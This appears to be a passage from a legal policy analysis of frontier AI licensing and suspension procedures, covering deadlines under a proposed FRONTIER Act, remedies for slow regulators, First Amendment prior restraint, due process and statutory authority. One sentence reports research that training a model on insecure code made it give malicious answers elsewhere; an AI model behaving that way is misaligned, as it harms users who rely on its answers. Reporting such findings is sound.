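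A developer can speed this up a little by requesting a hearing on day 1. The Secretary must then decide by day 31, and the provisional order lapses seven days after the decision, so the Secretary would need to issue a final order by day 38. If the Secretary never decides, no final order can follow and the provisional order still lapses on day 45, so the delay doesn't hurt the developer beyond that date.

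A developer could also skip the hearing to try to reach a court sooner, since the Secretary may then issue a final order as early as day 11. But the Secretary could still wait until day 45, and the developer would have given up its chance to see and answer the evidence before the final order.

In 2026, the government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models after 18 days and cleared OpenAI's wider launch after 12, so under this timetable neither dispute would have reached the Secretary's deadline for a decision. In a dispute that short, the developer would benefit mainly from the written order, the order's conditions for lifting the restriction, and the right to an answer within 14 days of asking the Secretary to lift it.

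The bill lets courts hear a constitutional claim in the first 45 days only if it challenges section 8 itself or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act. Suppose a Secretary suspended a model to punish its developer for criticizing the president. The developer would be challenging how the Secretary used the power, not whether Congress could grant it, so the government could argue that no court could hear the claim yet. Judges are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims, but arguing over the point could take up much of the 45 days. Congress could avoid this argument by letting courts hear any constitutional claim immediately.

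Even with these gaps, the timetable is far faster than the one under drug law. Vanda's hearing on its jet lag drug was due to begin eight years after the company applied for approval.

### Four remedies for a slow regulator

A deadline matters only if something happens when the regulator misses it. The table compares four possible consequences.

| Remedy | If the regulator is slow | If the model is dangerous | Can officials undo a mistake? |
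|---|---|---|---|
| Deemed approval | The developer may release the model | The public bears the risk of a model that nobody has fully examined | Yes, by a later order, unless the weights are public |
| Automatic lapse | The developer may restore the model | The public bears the risk, despite some evidence of danger | Yes, if the law allows a new order and the weights are not public |
| Court-ordered deadline | The developer waits and pays for a lawsuit | The regulator can still refuse the model | Usually no release has happened yet |
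| Limited release | The developer loses sales, and excluded customers wait | The chosen users and anyone they could harm bear the risk | Mostly, if the developer hosts the model |

Suppose a regulator follows the 1938 drug law's rule of deemed approval and misses its deadline for one model in five. Suppose also that one model in 20 is dangerous. If missed deadlines were unrelated to danger, one model in 100 would be dangerous and reach the market without a full review. The real share would probably be higher, because models with new and worrying abilities are likely to take the longest to test.

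Under the American AI Security Act, a model is deemed approved if the reviewer has not decided within 30 days, or 60 with an extension. Sixty days is longer than a developer's typical lead over its rivals, but a review before release may harm a developer less than an emergency order of the same length, because a review required of every American developer delays its American rivals too. An emergency order stops one company while the others keep selling. Foreign rivals would gain in either case.

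The automatic lapse in the FRONTIER Act applies to a model that officials have already provisionally judged dangerous, so an accidental lapse is more worrying than a missed deadline for a routine review. However, the Secretary can prevent the lapse by making a written finding. An overworked department therefore seems more likely to issue a weak final order than to let a model it considers dangerous return, and a court would then have to identify the order's flaws.

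A court-ordered deadline avoids both kinds of automatic release, but it takes time to get one. Vanda waited about 16 months for a ruling on the FDA's delay. For AI, the law would have to set a deadline for the judge as well. A week might be enough if the only question were whether the regulator had missed its deadline, since the judge wouldn't need technical evidence.

Officials tried limited release in June 2026 with Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. Limited release resembles a clinical trial, in which a small group uses a product while the authorities collect evidence. But companies left off the list of users may have to compete with companies on it, and whoever chooses the users can reward friends. A law could require published criteria for the list and an end date for the limited stage.

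All four remedies are riskier if the developer intends to publish the weights. A developer that hosts its model can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June, although that wouldn't reverse an attack or retrieve answers that a rival has saved for distillation. Once the weights are public, anyone can copy them. A FRONTIER Act order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, but not a stranger who had downloaded the weights and was acting alone.

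A legislature could therefore let developers offer hosted access, but not publish the weights, if the regulator misses its deadline. This would mainly burden developers whose business depends on open models, so they would need a quick way to make the regulator decide.

### Prior restraint and the film censors

The First Amendment may also require fast appeals. It prohibits laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication. If releasing a model counts as speech, a law requiring permission to release it could be a prior restraint.

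*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines the legal challenges that a licensing law for AI models would face. It distinguishes licensing from an outright ban on publication. To justify such a ban, the government must show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1971 it failed to show this for the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War.

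In 1979, a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the same subject. A ban on publishing a model's weights would also become pointless once someone had leaked them.

For licensing, the leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one without submitting it, and the state prosecuted him even though it conceded that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the law did too little to protect people from a slow or mistaken censor. It required three safeguards:

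- The censor must, within a short and specified period, either license the film or go to court to stop it.
- The court must decide promptly.
- The censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film.

Mark and Scher add a fourth requirement from other cases, that the law must set clear standards for granting or denying a licence. The next table applies the three *Freedman* safeguards to drug law and the American AI proposals, on the assumption that releasing a model is protected speech.

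| Law or proposal | Prompt decision | Prompt court review | Burden on the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug statute | No, since disputes can last for years | No, only after a formal refusal | No, for safety and effectiveness |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Partly, since the model can be unavailable for 45 days first | No, ordinary review waits for a final order | Yes at the hearing, but in court the developer must show that the order is unlawful |
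| AEGIS draft (as reported) | No deadline reported for the judge | Yes, before any suspension | Yes |
| American AI Security Act (as reported) | Within 30 or 60 days | Not reported | Not reported |

The drug statute would not satisfy any of the three safeguards, but courts accept its procedure because selling a pill is not speech. If releasing a model is speech, Congress would take a legal risk by copying the FDA's rule that an applicant must prove its product safe and may not sell it until the agency agrees.

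In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher argue that approval regulation would probably be constitutional because its procedures provide enough safeguards, and they name the FDA as one of three models for it. The FDA's procedure is a problem for this argument because it doesn't require the government to bear the burden of proof or to decide promptly, and Mark and Scher recommend both. A law that followed their recommendations would resemble AEGIS more than the drug statute. It would also let most models through, because the government would bear the burden of proof and testers can seldom settle whether a frontier model is safe.

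Congress might avoid the full *Freedman* safeguards if a court considered the licensing rules content-neutral, meaning that they regulate speech regardless of what it says. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city could require permits for large events in its parks without those safeguards. The Court still required adequate standards to guide officials and effective review by a judge, so Mark and Scher go slightly too far when they conclude that such rules need no procedural safeguards.

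### Is releasing a model speech?

The Supreme Court has not decided whether software or a language model's answers are speech. The best-known court case supporting protection is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project, and export rules required him to get a licence before he published it online.

A panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to exchange ideas. It found that the encryption licensing rules were a prior restraint that lacked the *Freedman* safeguards. The EFF, a digital-rights group that challenged those rules in the 1990s, now uses the principle that "code is speech" against the export controls on Fable.

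*Bernstein* has limited value as a precedent. The appeals court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a larger panel could decide. The opinion also didn't hold that all software is expressive. The panel expressly left open whether object code, the version that a computer runs, is protected, although Mark and Scher write that the court refused to protect it.

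A court might treat the parts of a model differently. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers read and discuss, but not the weights. People don't discuss trillions of parameters individually, and the weights instruct a machine without conveying an idea to a person. On this view, the weights have the least protection, although they are the part lawmakers would most want to control through licensing.

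Defenders of First Amendment protection can answer that developers express themselves through a model's behaviour. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) compares Claude with the wedding websites in *303 Creative*, which the Supreme Court treated as pure speech in 2023 because the designer would create original words and images to convey a message. Anthropic's employees likewise write a "constitution" of values and use it to train Claude. The comparison works best for a rule about a model's opinions or tone, and is weaker for a rule about breaking into computers, since the developer isn't trying to express a view through that ability.

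A model's outputs have a stronger claim to First Amendment protection than its weights. A person who uses a model to write a pamphlet is still speaking, and people also have a right to receive speech, even from foreign propagandists. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that a speaker's power to cause harm is a reason to protect speech, not to deny that it is speech. According to thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, the policy writer Dean Ball wants lawyers to look for cases that go beyond "code is speech" and show that creating, distributing and using frontier AI are all protected expression.

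The case against protection is that a model also does things. Courts have often let the government regulate code for what it does, even when they accepted that the code might be expressive. Mark and Scher cite rulings on software that defeats copy protection and on digital files for making guns. An agent that attacks a hospital's network is hard to describe as a participant in public debate, even though it works by producing text.

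Recent rulings leave open whether AI output is speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. In August 2026 Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic, partly on First Amendment grounds. She decided that officials had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, so she didn't have to decide whether Claude was speech.

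The AI company xAI has challenged a California law that requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. Reason (2026) reports that a federal judge in California refused to block the law, concluding that it probably compelled only commercial speech, which gets less constitutional protection. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that xAI has appealed. If the judge's reasoning survives, Congress could more easily defend a duty to disclose test results than a power to stop a release.

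The standard a court applies may depend on the ground for refusal. If officials refuse a model because it completes too many attacks on simulated networks, they can argue that they are regulating what it does. A court that agreed would apply intermediate scrutiny, asking whether the rule is substantially related to an important government interest.

If officials refuse to approve a model because it explains how to make a pathogen, they are objecting to the content of its answers. A court might then apply strict scrutiny, under which the rule must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few rules pass, but in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. Mark and Scher think officials could cite that case to defend limits on help with biological weapons, while more speculative fears about losing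 control of AI might not persuade a court.

The two kinds of ground can overlap, because testers usually examine a model through text and a developer may have to retrain it to pass. Researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it give malicious answers in unrelated conversations. Safety training could likewise change what a model writes about politics, which would give a developer a stronger First Amendment claim. A drafter could reduce this risk by defining dangerous capabilities narrowly and forbidding officials to consider the opinions a model expresses.

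### When the Constitution requires a hearing

Even if releasing a model isn't speech, the Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking liberty or property without due process of law. Mark and Scher discuss the Fourteenth Amendment, which applies to the states, but courts use much the same tests for both. A developer must first show that it has a legally protected interest.

Under *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a person has a constitutional right to a hearing over a government benefit only if they have "a legitimate claim of entitlement" to it, not just a hope of receiving it. Such a claim usually comes from a contract or statute. In *Roth*, a state university declined to renew a lecturer's one-year contract and gave no reason. The Supreme Court held that he had no right to a hearing because nothing in his contract entitled him to another year.

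The wording of an AI law could therefore decide whether an applicant has a constitutional right to a hearing. If officials must approve a model unless a listed ground applies, as under the drug statute, a developer has a good argument that it is entitled to approval once it meets the conditions. It has no such entitlement if officials may approve whatever they think is in the public interest. A closed list of grounds can thus help a developer get a hearing as well as argue its case there.

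Mark and Scher advise Congress to specify when the entitlement begins, and they warn that a licence without an end date would create an indefinite entitlement. Specifying the start would reduce litigation. Setting an end date would favour the government over the developer, because officials could let an unwelcome licence expire without proving anything. A law could instead provide for periodic renewal but allow officials to refuse it only on the same listed grounds and with the same hearing.

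A developer may also have a protected interest in its reputation. Lin found that Anthropic had one because the government had both publicly labelled it a risk to national security and barred it from federal work. Nine days earlier, the federal appeals court in Washington had applied the same reasoning to Hesai, which the government had listed as a Chinese military company. Lin didn't decide whether Anthropic also had a property interest.

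This reasoning could help a developer if a published order declared its model an imminent catastrophic risk and restricted its use. It would help less if a first application were refused without publicity, because that might not damage the developer's reputation. The ruling also might not last, since the government was expected to fight it, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

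Once a developer has a protected interest, courts weigh how important that interest is, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much another safeguard would burden the government. Anthropic's case shows how a simple notice can prevent a mistake. Officials feared that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, but Anthropic couldn't reach or alter a model once the military had deployed it, and the military tested each new version first. The company could have explained this if officials had asked before the designation.

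An emergency can justify acting first and holding the hearing afterwards. Courts have allowed officials to seize diseased food without prior notice, and to freeze assets that a suspected terrorist group might otherwise move. But Lin required evidence of urgency, not just a reference to national security. She also found no urgency in the military's concerns about future Claude models, because the military controlled when it would start using them.

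Her point about future models matters for licensing because the public can't yet use an unreleased model, so officials reviewing it usually have time to show the developer their evidence and hear its answer before refusing. Theft or an attack from inside the laboratory could be an exception. An emergency order against a released model is easier to defend without a prior hearing, and the FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to explain in writing why there was no time for one.

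Officials must also be able to explain why they treated one developer differently from others. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of a resident's land before it would connect her to the water supply, but only 15 feet from her neighbours. The Supreme Court let her claim proceed because the Constitution forbids irrational differences in treatment, even when they affect only one person. Mark and Scher expect few AI developers to win on this ground, but they advise regulators to document each developer's failures.

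### Why a licensing power needs a statute

Federal officials have only the powers that the Constitution or Congress gives them. Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court now looks for clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it held that a general power to set emission standards for power plants didn't allow the Environmental Protection Agency to push the country from coal towards other sources of electricity. A general power over exports or defence supplies would be a similarly weak basis for licensing every frontier model, though courts may apply the doctrine less strictly when national security is at stake.

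The June export controls show how poorly an older law can fit AI. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if someone "releases" the technology. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access is not a release. Its rules also exclude object code from this kind of export, although a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. Both positions weaken the argument that access to Fable was an export because a rival might distil the model. A Biden-era rule would have created an export category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

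Lawfare points out that even if some of Fable's answers counted as controlled technology, whether that could justify banning all foreign access depended on how well Anthropic's filters worked.

The Defense Production Act, which helps the government obtain supplies for national defence, isn't a good substitute. Mark and Scher argue that it lets a president secure scarce goods, not keep them off the market. In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply Claude to the military without the company's restrictions. That use is much closer to the Act's purpose than forbidding a company to release a model.

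Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the authority to license frontier models and that Congress must grant it explicitly. Their legal reasoning is persuasive, but in 2026 the government restricted two companies' models anyway and ended the restrictions before a court ruled on them. Requiring a statute protects a developer only if a judge can hear the case while the restriction is in force.

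Mark and Scher also want Congress to exempt AI licensing from several of the usual steps for making regulations. A major rule normally goes to the White House budget office for up to 90 days, then to the public for 30 to 60 days of comment, and back to the budget office for up to 90 more. If both White House reviews take the full 90 days, these steps take 210 to 240 days, not counting the time needed to write the rule or answer the comments.

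A separate law on government paperwork can delay new questionnaires and reporting forms. The paper says this process can take up to 208 days, but the steps it lists add up to 268 days when the budget office's final 60-day review is included. A regulator that found a flaw in its safety test could therefore have to keep using that test while several new models took the lead.

The FRONTIER Act requires public comment on regulations but gives the Under Secretary for AI Security 180 days to issue the main ones, which is less time than the full ordinary rulemaking sequence takes. Mark and Scher note that such a deadline can imply an exemption from the budget office's review.

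Keeping some public comment seems wise. Outsiders can use it to point out that a test is badly scored or favours one company, and a court can later check whether officials answered them. If Congress removed public comment completely, the regulator could change a test just before a developer applied. Congress could instead let an urgent new test take effect at once but make it expire after six months unless the regulator had published it for comment and responded to the objections.
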